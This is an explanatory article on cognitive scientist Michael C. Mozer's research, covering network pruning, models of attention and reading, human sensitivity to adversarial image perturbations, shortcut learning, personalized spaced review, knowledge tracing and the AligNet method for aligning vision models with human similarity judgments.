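# Michael C. Mozer on aligning machine representations with human cognition

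## Who Mozer is and what it means to compare human and machine representations

Michael C. Mozer is a cognitive scientist at Google DeepMind and a professor emeritus at the University of Colorado Boulder. Since the 1980s he has worked on artificial neural networks, computer systems in which many simple connected units learn from examples. He has used them to explain how people see, read and remember, and to build better machines. Much of this work concerns representations, the patterns of internal activity with which a brain or a network encodes inputs such as pictures or words. Two systems can give the same answer to a question while encoding the input quite differently, and the difference may show only when they are given new inputs. Mozer and his co-authors have studied how people's representations differ from those of networks, how training can bring the two closer, and how that might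 benefit people who use AI.

### Career

Mozer received his doctorate in cognitive science from the University of California at San Diego in 1987, according to his biographical page, *Michael Mozer*. Academic Tree's *Michael C. Mozer* lists Don Norman as his supervisor. San Diego was then a centre of connectionism, the attempt to explain mental abilities through the joint activity of many simple, neuron-like units instead of explicit symbolic rules. Such a system stores its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between units and learns by changing them. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* traces the movement to work by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, who set out their theory in two volumes in 1986. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams also demonstrated the power of backpropagation, a training procedure that calculates how a small change in each connection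 would alter the network's error, then adjusts all the connections to reduce that error.

After a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto, Mozer came to Boulder in 1988 and stayed for about thirty years. Neural networks soon went out of favour. In an undated interview, CU Connections' *Five questions for Michael Mozer*, he recalled how hard it had been to persuade colleagues that they deserved study, and described deep learning as "just a modern rebranding of neural nets". He later joined Google Brain, which Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023. He has also chaired the Cognitive Science Society and served as secretary of the foundation behind NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

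### Finding out which units matter

A trained network may solve its task perfectly and leave its makers none the wiser about how. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, compared networks with brains on this point: open either one up and what you see is "a big pile of goo". Mozer and Paul Smolensky, a colleague at Boulder, proposed in the late 1980s to find out which units a network needs and to cut away the rest. They defined the relevance of unit i as the rise in error when the unit goes:

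ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

Here E is the network's total error on its training examples. The size of a unit's outgoing connections is a poor substitute for this measure, since the effects of large connections can cancel out, or the unit's activity may hardly vary from one example to the next. But calculating the measure directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires a separate pass through all the examples for every unit.

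The shortcut is to imagine a valve on each unit. A coefficient αᵢ multiplies the unit's output before it reaches the next layer, so that αᵢ = 1 leaves the unit as it was and αᵢ = 0 silences it. Relevance is then the error at αᵢ = 0 minus the error at αᵢ = 1. Now take the slope of the error at αᵢ = 1 and assume that the error follows a straight line all the way down to zero. Closing the valve changes αᵢ by −1, which gives

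ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1

A backward pass much like the one in ordinary backpropagation computes this derivative without removing anything. Because the derivative fluctuates a good deal during training, Mozer and Smolensky used a running average, with weight 0.8 on the old estimate and 0.2 on the new value.

They also had to change the error measure. Training used squared error, whose slope approaches zero as an output nears its target, so a unit that helps produce accurate outputs looks useless. They demonstrated this on a network with two hidden units (units between input and output). One handled a general rule covering 15 of 16 cases, and the other handled the single exception. Squared error rated the exception unit slightly more important, at 0.033 against 0.029. With the absolute difference between target and output, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

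The straight-line assumption is crude. In a test with four inputs, one of which predicted the answer perfectly, that input's true relevance was 5.36, but the estimate was 0.46. The other three inputs scored near zero on both measures, however, and trimming depends only on which unit ranks lowest. The connection strengths were a worse guide because they followed each input's correlation with the answer, so a redundant input with a correlation of 0.6 still had a sizeable weight.

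Skeletonization trains a network until its outputs are close enough to their targets, removes the least relevant unit, and trains the network again. In one test, the network had to tell "east" trains from "west" trains using seven features. Only two of the 21 possible pairs of features are enough to do this, so removing features at random would succeed 9.5% of the time. Skeletonization ended with a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. It could also help networks learn. On a task in which two control inputs decide which of four other inputs to copy, networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs. Networks that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed, and they needed slightly less training in total (a median of 45 passes through the examples against 52). With random input-output pairs, trimming lowered the average failure rate from 17% to 8.3%, but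 the trimmed networks failed more often on one of the ten training sets.

These are toy problems, and the experimenter had to decide beforehand how many units to cut. Relevance also indicates only that a unit matters, not what the unit encodes or whether a person would encode the same thing.

### A network as a theory of reading

Mozer's doctoral thesis, *The perception of multiple objects*, started from human perception. It presented MORSEL, a network model of how people recognise several letters or words at once. The model had limits that resembled human ones, such as interference between neighbouring items. It also predicted that people would miss repeated instances of an object when they could not focus attention on each, and Mozer's experiments confirmed this.

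A harder test came from brain injury. People with neglect dyslexia may ignore the beginning of a word or the left-hand word of a pair, even when the letters fall in an intact part of their visual field. In *On the Interaction of Selective Attention and Lexical Knowledge*, Mozer and Behrmann examined a puzzle in these patients' errors. One patient read 28% of short words correctly when they began right beside the point of fixation, but 44% when they began slightly further to the right. This suggests that attention selects by location, before the brain recognises the word. Yet patients are more likely to report both words when shown COW and BOY side by side than when shown SUN and FLY, which suggests that words compete only after the brain has recognised them.

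In MORSEL both can be true. The input is a grid of detectors for short lines and line endings. An attention network picks out a region of the grid, and the recognition network favours features from that region, though weakened features from elsewhere still get through. A last stage cleans up the result using knowledge of which letter groups go together and which words exist. Mozer and Marlene Behrmann, a psychologist then in Toronto, left the recognition network intact and damaged only the connections from the grid to the attention network, severely at the far left and progressively less towards the right.

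When shown two three-letter words, the undamaged model attended to the left-hand word on 41.3% of trials, the right-hand word on 40.8%, and a mixture of the two on the rest. After the damage, it attended to exactly the right-hand word on 76.2% of trials and never to the left-hand word alone. Moving a word to the right strengthened the signal from its first letters, as the patient's scores would suggest. The effect of COW and BOY comes from the model's last stage, where knowledge of the compound helps restore the half that attention has weakened. The damage spares a second route through which instructions can steer attention. This fits the results of another patient, who reported the left-hand word on only 4% of trials but read both words correctly on 56% when told to report the left one first.

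Mozer and Behrmann chose the site of the damage because it would produce neglect, so the model's basic bias to the right is weaker evidence than its other results. The better evidence is that one kind of damage accounts for several symptoms that had seemed to contradict one another, in a model Mozer had built earlier to explain healthy readers. One weakness is that the simulations replaced the full recognition network with a simpler algorithm, because the version Mozer had trained covered only about 600 of the roughly 6,500 letter groups that English needs. Mozer and Behrmann acknowledged that the "nuts and bolts" of MORSEL were probably wrong. They were arguing for a few principles, such as early selection by location and incomplete suppression of whatever is not selected, and they accepted that any model with those principles should do as well.

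Mozer and Sitton (1998) made this into a general standard in *Computational modeling of spatial attention*. They wrote that a model will be wrong in some detail and that modellers will keep adding to it as new findings come in. By their standard, a model is good if it grows much more slowly than the body of findings it explains.

### Two lines of research

The University of Colorado Boulder's page *Mike Mozer* divides his research into two threads. "Human optimization" means software that helps people learn, remember and decide. "Cognitively informed machine learning" means learning algorithms that draw on what is known about human perception and thought. Models of the mind connect the two threads. A model that predicts how someone will behave can show how best to teach or help that person, and its mechanisms may suggest a design for a machine.

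A small study by Mozer's student Shruthi Sukumar shows how a model of behaviour can help people decide. Players of a simple video game could wait in a long queue for a large reward or switch to a short queue for a smaller one. Waiting brought more reward per unit of time, but players often gave up. After a few minutes of play, the software built a model of each player and used it to predict which small bonuses along the way would lead that player to the highest total. His group took the same approach to memory in its studies of personalized review, which used a model of forgetting to schedule each student's revision.

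The case for borrowing from human cognition to design machines rests on Mozer and Mark Sitton's belief that its limits are not arbitrary. Their example was attention. A visual system that must recognise o kinds of object in any of p horizontal and p vertical positions, r orientations and s sizes faces o × p² × r × s possibilities, perhaps 100 million. If it first selects one object's position, orientation and size, only o remain, perhaps 10,000. Their network, trained to recognise letters without an attention mechanism, missed 10% of letters in displays of two and 37% in displays of four. Taking in one thing at a time, an apparent human weakness, may therefore be a sensible way to cope with limited hardware, and a machine with limited hardware might do well to copy it.

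It is less certain that machines need such help. Mozer told CU Connections that researchers had explored the methods behind the AI boom around 1990, and that faster computers and bigger data sets had since made them work. On that account, scale contributed more to the boom than psychology did. He said that only a few insights into the mind had so far helped to build smarter machines, though he expected many more. His own attempts include work on recurrent networks, which feed their earlier internal state back into their next step. One example is focused backpropagation, a method from the late 1980s for training these networks.

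### Comparing representations

Researchers can bring a network closer to people by borrowing a mechanism from human cognition or by comparing the network's representations with people's. The comparison requires a way to measure both.

MORSEL represents a word as a pattern of activity over units that each respond to a small group of letters. MONEY activates the units for MON, ONE and NEY, among others. The activity levels of all the units, taken in a fixed order, form an embedding, which is a representation in the form of a list of numbers. Each word is then a point in a space where similar words lie close together. Which words are similar depends on what the units encode. Here, MONEY lies near MONKEY, which shares several of its letter groups, and far from CASH, which shares none.

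Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose we place three animals by how alike a person judges them to be, with the dog at (1, 1), the wolf at (2, 1) and the goldfish at (5, 4). The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their coordinates, so the dog and the goldfish are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart.

Network A has learned from photographs in which dogs and goldfish appear indoors and wolves in snow. It puts the dog at (2, 2), the goldfish at (2, 3) and the wolf at (6, 5). Network B puts the dog at (10, 0), the wolf at (10, 2) and the goldfish at (4, 8).

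| Distance between | Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Dog and goldfish | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Wolf and goldfish | 4.2 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

Network B's coordinates are very different from the person's, but every distance is exactly double, so the relative similarities among the animals are the same. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' internal representations match in this way. One common way to measure it is to correlate the two lists of distances. Here the correlation with the person is 1 for Network B and about −0.73 for Network A.

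Researchers can't observe such coordinates in a person directly, so they infer them from judgments. In the odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three images and picks the one that fits least, which shows which two they treat as most alike. The person and Network B would pick the goldfish, while Network A would pick the wolf. A single choice provides little information, because a network that barely distinguished the three animals could make the same one. Determining a space takes a great many choices. AligNet, a method Mozer developed with colleagues, uses such human judgments to train vision models.

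Representational alignment is distinct from value alignment, which is the agreement of an AI system's goals and conduct with what people want or ought to want. Either can occur without the other. A camera that sorts animals just as a zoologist would is equally useful to a poacher, and an ordinary thermostat does what its owner wants without representing the world as people do. Representational alignment might still help with safety indirectly, if people can better predict how a system will treat a new case when it groups cases as they do, but that needs its own evidence.

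Mozer's public record is mainly scientific. The bibliographic page *Michael C. Mozer* lists at least 165 papers between 1988 and 2025, and there is no known interview, talk or signed statement by him on AI risk, safety or governance. One of the latest papers on ML Anthology's page *Mozer, Michael Curtis* is *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), written with Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and others, which is about how to remove learned information from a network so that it stays removed.

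## Experiments on what people and networks notice and remember

A network can label ordinary photographs about as well as people do and still rely on details that people overlook. Adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image chosen to make a network misclassify it, reveal this difference. A network may label a perturbed photograph of an elephant "clock" with high confidence, while a person sees an elephant with a little noise at most. Mozer and colleagues asked whether these changes also affect people, but too slightly for the usual tests to detect.

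### Perturbed images and human judgments

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which had Mozer as one of its senior co-authors, begins with an experiment in which 38 people saw each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. They chose between the true class and the class that a perturbation added to the photograph was meant to suggest, such as dog and cat. The perturbation changed no pixel by more than 32 levels on the usual intensity scale of 0 to 255. As a control, the experimenters added the same perturbations upside down, which keeps the amount of noise but largely removes the effect on networks. People made more errors with the upright perturbations, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

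This result has two problems. Changes of 32 levels are large enough to hide parts of the animal, and a choice between dog and cat doesn't show whether a perturbed dog looks more like a cat or only less like a dog. Participants still made more errors with the upright perturbations when they had unlimited time (13.5% against 8.9%), so some of the original effect may have come from hidden detail.

The main experiments therefore had no time limit and used maximum changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" They could not choose based on the photograph's obvious content, because both versions shared it. Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants and used a different comparison.

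| The two images | Strength | Weakness | Choices above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to look more cat-like to networks, and the same cat altered to look less so | The question is a natural one | Sharpening or blurring might explain the choice | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that alteration mirrored left to right | Both alterations contain the same amount of noise | One image may still look more distorted | 5 to 7 points |
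| One object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | The same pair gets different answers when the question changes | The question is odd when the photograph shows an omelette | 5 to 7 points |

Another check indicated that people were not just picking the more distorted image in the mirrored comparison. In each experiment, all four target classes biased people's choices in the direction the networks predicted, and even the 2-level changes had a reliable effect.

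The effect on people was very small, though. With 2-level changes in the last of these designs, people chose as predicted on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Relative to the 50% expected by chance, the network's bias was almost 18 times as large. The perturbations also make networks misclassify the images, whereas people still recognise the original object. People and networks agreed only weakly on which images had the largest effect, with rank correlations between their biases ranging from 0.13 to 0.29.

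Another experiment compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, with self-attention networks, which can relate any part of an image to any other. When Veerabadran and colleagues paired images altered with each design, participants more often chose the one from the self-attention networks as looking like the target. Those networks rely somewhat more on shape, as people do, and their perturbations follow the edges of objects more closely. But when each design was tested separately, the human bias was 52.5% for self-attention and 51.5% for convolution, too small a difference to show which design influenced people more. The researchers concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. That is plausible, but the experiments did not identify the patterns. Edge strength, the best candidate, had a correlation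 of only 0.16 with people's choices.

Earlier claims that people and networks agree about adversarial images had met strong criticism. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone reported that around 90% of their participants agreed with a network's labels for meaningless-looking images more often than expected by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). In the test with 48 possible labels, the average participant matched the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. Under the original counting method, even blindfolded participants would have shown about 45% agreement.

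Dujmović and colleagues also showed how much agreement between people and the network depends on the choice of labels. The network labelled one image, which contained a bright orange curve, a volcano. "Volcano" is a good guess when the other labels are random, but much less obvious when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5% with labels chosen to compete, against a chance rate of 25%. With noise-like images that the researchers generated themselves, agreement fell to chance.

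The 2023 design addresses the objection about labels, because both versions of the photograph shared the same colours and shapes, so participants could not use these to rule out an answer. The objection about the size of the effect still stands. Dujmović and colleagues had already accepted that the brief-glimpse experiment, first published in 2018, found a small effect, but they argued that a network that is highly confident where people barely lean one way is a poor model of human vision. The gap between 52% and 85.3% supports their argument. The two teams also used different kinds of image, so the bias in altered photographs does not overturn the chance-level results for images made from scratch.

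In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) suggested, as a lesson for safety, that vision models might become more robust if their representations were closer to human ones, which the AligNet work later tested. They also proposed using people's susceptibility to perturbations to judge how closely a model matches human vision, and called for research into how such technologies affect people as well as machines. The 2023 paper had raised the possibility that someone could alter images on a large scale to make, say, a politician look more trustworthy. The experiments did not test this, since they covered only objects and animals.

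### Why networks take shortcuts

Networks give weight to signals that people barely use, even when the input contains better ones. Vision networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify mainly by texture, while people go by shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, including Mozer, set out to explain this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

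In real photographs the two are hard to separate, so the team built an artificial task. Every example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. Both tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign alone gives the correct class y:

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

The network sees neither number directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

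x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

where w_c and w_s are fixed random directions and the α values set the availability of each feature. Raising α_s makes the shortcut stronger in the input without making it more informative, much as writing heights in millimetres instead of metres tells you nothing new about who is tall. A statistically ideal classifier would take no notice. If a network relies more on the shortcut as α_s rises, the cause must lie in the network or its training.

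After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 test points that covered every combination of the two features, including those where the features indicated different classes. The researchers measured how much each network's answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, then subtracted the same score for the ideal classifier. This difference, called the shortcut bias, is zero for a network that weighs the two features ideally.

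When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. They could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, if it was sufficiently more available. For example, a shortcut 64 times as strong but only 85% predictive produced a clear bias. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, showed relatively little bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

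Hermann and colleagues also analysed the problem mathematically. Let a be a feature's availability and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with its predictivity. For a very wide network with one layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), they found that reliance is biased towards the feature with the larger product a × μ. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ values of about 1.28 and 1.04. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the bias favours the less predictive feature once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. For a linear network, availability made no difference.

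The paper's abstract calls the tendency "a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures", but the theorem covers only one hidden layer and relies on several approximations. It establishes the direction of the bias but not its size, because the difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity analysed.

The image experiments are better evidence that the problem matters in practice. The team trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to sort birds photographed against land or water backgrounds. The bird itself was 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on test images where bird and background indicated different labels, much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background all improved accuracy.

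These results date from 2023, and the networks were small by current standards. Veerabadran and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks resist adversarial attacks better when trained on more data. Scale may therefore also weaken some shortcuts, but the bird experiments did not test this. They also had no human participants, so the contrast with people relies on separate research showing that people classify by shape.

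### Timing review to suit the student

Mozer's work on memory uses models to predict what a person will remember. It builds on the spacing effect, which is that people remember material longer when they spread out their practice than when they do it all at once. Schools give students little reason to space their practice, because the next quiz usually covers the current chapter. A teacher can't easily work out which of hundreds of words each student is about to forget.

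Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*, used a model called DASH, for difficulty, ability and study history. It predicts the probability that student s will recall item i:

P(recall) = logistic[aₛ − dᵢ + Σ_w (φ_w log(1 + c_w) − ψ_w log(1 + n_w))]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Here aₛ is the student's ability and dᵢ is the item's difficulty. The sum runs over five overlapping time windows: the past hour, day, week, month and the whole period of study. Within each window, n_w is the number of times the student has tried the item and c_w is the number of correct attempts. The model learns the weights φ_w and ψ_w from data. Because of the logarithms, each extra attempt counts for less than the one before.

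DASH represents forgetting by dropping older attempts from its shorter time windows. Suppose a student got a word wrong 15 days ago and right 9 days ago. Both attempts count in the month and whole-period windows, but in no others. Three weeks later neither counts in the month window, so the prediction changes even though the student has done nothing. Two attempts are very little evidence about one student and one word, so the model estimates its weights, abilities and difficulties from all the students' answers.

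The trial took place in a middle school near Denver, where 179 eighth-graders with the same teacher used flash-card software for a semester of Spanish. They learned ten chapters, about one a week. For each student, the software divided the words in every chapter at random among three methods of review:

- Massed review stayed with the current chapter, as these students had tended to do when they could choose for themselves.
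- Generic spaced review went back to the previous chapter, a delay of about a week that earlier studies had found close to ideal for a semester.
- Personalized review could draw on any earlier chapter and used DASH to decide which words the student most needed to see. Simulations had favoured words with a predicted chance of recall near one in three.

Each method provided about eight review trials per word, so total practice was the same. At the end of the semester, students remembered 12.4% more of the words from personalized review than from massed review, and 8.3% more than from generic spaced review. Four weeks later, these advantages had grown to 16.5% and 10.0%. Among students who took both exams, only 13.5% did better with massed review than with personalized review. These are large effects for software that students used for about 30 minutes a week, roughly a tenth of the time they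 spent on the course.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from tailoring review to each student, because personalized review also covered older material. The average gap between reviews of a word was 4.7 days, against 1.7 for the generic schedule. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that reviewing old material indiscriminately would probably not help, since it takes time away from newer material. A fourth group of words, reviewed at random from all earlier chapters, would have tested that. According to CU Boulder (2014), the software had been tested only in foreign language classes, though Mozer expected it to help in other subjects, including mathematics.

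### Psychological theory and big data

Mozer and Lindsey (2017) subtitled *Predicting and Improving Memory Retention* "Psychological Theory Matters in the Big Data Era", a broader claim they drew from this work. In *Mozer & Lindsey*, a set of reading notes on the chapter, Matuschak describes the central idea as constraining general-purpose machine learning with what psychologists know about memory. A theory of forgetting supplies much of the relationship between a student's recall on Monday and on Friday, which a purely statistical model would have to learn from scratch.

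The classroom data support a modest version of the claim. Over nearly 600,000 practice trials, DASH predicted answers better than models that left out forgetting or differences between students and items. But Lindsey and colleagues also tried versions of DASH based on two different theories of memory, and all of them performed about equally well, so the finer details of the theory made little difference.

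Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) put theory to a harder test in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* Knowledge tracing predicts whether a student will get the next exercise right from their earlier answers. The traditional Bayesian model assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered each skill. It uses four probabilities per skill: that the student knew it at the start, learns it on a given exercise, guesses correctly without it, and slips despite knowing it. In 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which uses a recurrent network instead, and reported a large improvement. For 50 skills, the network had about 250,000 adjustable values, compared with 200 in the Bayesian model.

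Khajah and colleagues suspected that the network was using a few simple facts that the Bayesian model left out. They extended the Bayesian model to include forgetting and differences in students' ability, and to let it regroup exercises into skills. Forgetting adds a probability F of losing a skill at each step, including steps when the student practises something else. If F is 0.1, the chance of losing the skill within three steps is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The table gives each model's AUC, which measures how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones in advance. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

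| Data | Extended Bayesian model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Middle-school Spanish | 0.846 | 0.836 |

On the mathematics data, almost a third of the originally reported gap seemed to come from scoring the two models differently. Adding forgetting to the Bayesian model removed another half. Khajah and colleagues concluded that the network succeeded because it was flexible, not because it discovered new representations. They thought such discovery mattered far more in tasks such as recognising images. The two approaches look about equal overall, although the Bayesian model's only sizeable advantage was on simulated students.

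They also argued that the Bayesian model is easier to interpret, because psychologists understand what a forgetting rate or a student's ability is. Its regrouped skills are less clear, and *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) points out that skills found by a machine are hard to interpret in either kind of model. Later work also weakened the case for complexity itself. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (2023), Vie and Kashima found that simplifying part of the deep network could improve its predictions.

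*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested four large language models on predicting whether students would answer questions correctly. The best model was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for always predicting a correct answer. These were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 with no training for the task, so the result is weak evidence about what the strongest current models could do. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, found that specialised knowledge-tracing models were more accurate than language models, and far faster and cheaper to run. That supports training on student data, but not necessarily psychological theory, since a specialised model may contain very little of it. However, *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) cites work that reached state-of-the-art accuracy by combining language models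 with models of students' answer histories, though it describes such methods as generally opaque.

The best recent argument for theory, in Schill's *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (2026), concerns the use of predictions to schedule reviews. Schill accepts that large neural networks and similar methods predict recall most accurately. But the records used to train and test them come from existing review software, so they cover only the gaps between reviews that the software chose. A new scheduler has to consider other gaps, where a model can be badly wrong without scoring worse on the usual tests. Schill therefore prefers a small model with a reason for every term. The proposed model has 7 adjustable values, compared with 34 in a leading rival, and it came within about 1% of the rival on two measures of accuracy and 3% on a third.

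This claim is narrower and more convincing than Mozer and Lindsey's, but it still rests mostly on argument. By Schill's own reasoning, results on existing records can't show which model would handle unfamiliar gaps best. That would take a live trial, and Schill reports that the field has none comparing the leading algorithms. The Denver trial tested a schedule based on memory theory with real students, but only against two simple rules.

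## Training vision models on human similarity judgments

The experiments with perturbed images and shortcuts exposed differences between people and networks. In separate work, Mozer and colleagues have tried to reduce these differences by training networks on people's judgments of which images are alike.

### Predicting which birds look alike

In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) gave two reasons for making networks' representations of images more like people's. Human vision is robust, so networks with similar representations might be useful for more tasks. A network that predicts people's judgments could also be used in place of human participants, for example when searching for the best way to train people.

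The data came from an earlier study that used photographs of 16 bird species, 13 of each. Some participants saw a query bird and chose which of two reference birds looked more like it. Others picked the two best matches out of eight, which gives 12 comparisons because each of the two chosen birds was judged more similar to the query than each of the six rejected ones. The data contained 112,784 comparisons in total.

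The researchers left the network itself alone. They took VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and used the 4,096 numbers in its last layer but one as each photograph's embedding. All they trained was the rule for comparing two embeddings:

s(q, r) = z_qᵀ W z_r

Here z_q and z_r are the embeddings of the query and the reference, and W is a square matrix of weights. The formula multiplies every number in one embedding by every number in the other, weights each product by an entry of W, and adds up the results. The probability of choosing the first reference is then logistic[s(q, r₁) − s(q, r₂)], which approaches 0 or 1 when one reference is much more similar to the query than the other.

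Without training W, the model matched 67.8% of human choices, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier method by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, which only changes the weight of each of the 4,096 numbers, matched 78.0%. With no restrictions on W, the model matched 90.3%.

Part of that last gain came from letting similarity be asymmetric. A distance is the same in both directions, but psychologists have long known that similarity judgments may not be. People might judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea, because they think of leadership in the first comparison and size in the second. Suppose bird A has the embedding (1, 0) and bird B has (0, 1). If the top-right entry of W is 0.8 and the bottom-left entry is 0.2, the similarity of A to B is 0.8 and that of B to A is 0.2. A symmetric W makes those two entries equal, so swapping the query and reference birds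 doesn't change their similarity.

The evidence for asymmetry is indirect. The symmetric model had the form W = VᵀV, which also prevents any bird from having a negative similarity to itself, so removing the restriction allowed negative self-similarity as well as asymmetry. A clearer test would compare people's answers about the same two birds with the roles swapped.

An unrestricted W has nearly 17 million entries, about 185 for every comparison in the training data, yet Attarian and colleagues saw no drop in accuracy on new comparisons as they made the model larger. However, those comparisons used photographs that also appeared in training, which qualifies the 90.3% figure. Accuracy was lower on new photographs, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. The lower accuracy matters because the method was meant to work for any image, and even the new photographs were all of birds.

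### How AligNet works

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes AligNet, a method that covers a much wider range of objects and changes the network itself. Mozer is one of the nine authors, but the preprint's statement of contributions has no entry for him, so his share of the work is unclear. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the *Nature* version that November as "a step towards building more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems".

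The paper addresses the tendency of vision models to miss broad distinctions even when they capture fine ones. They place similar dog breeds close together but don't consistently represent that dogs and fish are both animals. One standard model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background.

Training directly on human judgments doesn't solve this. THINGS, a large public collection, has 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people, but they concern only 1,854 images. When the researchers fine-tuned models on it directly, the models overfitted and usually became worse at learning new categories. AligNet therefore uses the human data to adjust one model, the teacher, which then produces judgments about far more images:

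1. The researchers fit the teacher to THINGS. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with text. They leave its network unchanged and learn a transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, with a penalty that helps preserve its existing fine distinctions. The targets are estimates of how divided people would be over each triplet, instead of single answers. This raises the teacher's agreement with human choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the noise ceiling, set by how far people agree with one another, is 66.7%.
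2. They run the ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million photographs, through the adjusted teacher and sort the embeddings into clusters of similar images.
3. They generate 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplies a probability for each possible odd one out.
4. They fine-tune another vision model, the student, to match those probabilities. A second penalty keeps the student's connection strengths close to their original values, so that it retains what it had already learned.

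For a triplet of a dog, a wolf and a goldfish, the teacher's similarities might be 2 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and goldfish, and 0 for wolf and goldfish. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each similarity and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Teacher's similarity | Teacher's probability | Student's similarity | Student's probability |
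|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | Goldfish | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Dog and goldfish | Wolf | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Wolf and goldfish | Dog | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |

The student can't decide whether the dog belongs with the wolf or the goldfish. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

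D = Σ p log(p/q) ≈ 0.30 − 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.12

The divergence would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were identical. To reduce it, training raises the student's similarity for dog and wolf relative to the other two pairs. If the target were simply "goldfish", the student would do best by becoming completely certain. The teacher's 0.24 preserves the information that the wolf is a less likely but reasonable answer. (The example leaves out one step: the real method divides the student's similarities by 100 before applying the softmax.)

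AligNet lacks the asymmetry that improved the bird model. It applies the same transformation to every image, so the similarity of dog to wolf always equals that of wolf to dog. The odd-one-out task has no query, so it gives little opportunity to measure asymmetry.

### Agreement with people

To test the student models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Coarse triplets show three different kinds of thing, fine triplets show three images of the same kind, and boundary triplets show two of one kind and one of another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point when it picks the same image as the majority.

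The table gives the range across five students of the same size that had been trained in different ways, such as by classifying images or writing captions. As a control, the researchers also trained students with a teacher that had been trained without the first step, and so without any human odd-one-out choices.

| Triplets | Before | Control: unadjusted teacher | AligNet | Agreement among people |
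|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 49–56% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 55–60% | 60–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–90% | 88–92% | 93–94% | 89% |

On coarse and boundary triplets, the AligNet models scored higher than people did, which means they had become better than a typical individual at predicting the most common answer. The task has no correct answer, so the scores don't show that the models judged similarity better than people. The models could score higher because the researchers calculated the human score by comparing each person's choice with the majority choice of the other four. Suppose four people choose the goldfish and one chooses the wolf. The four each agree with the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so human agreement is 80%, while a model that chooses the goldfish scores 100%.

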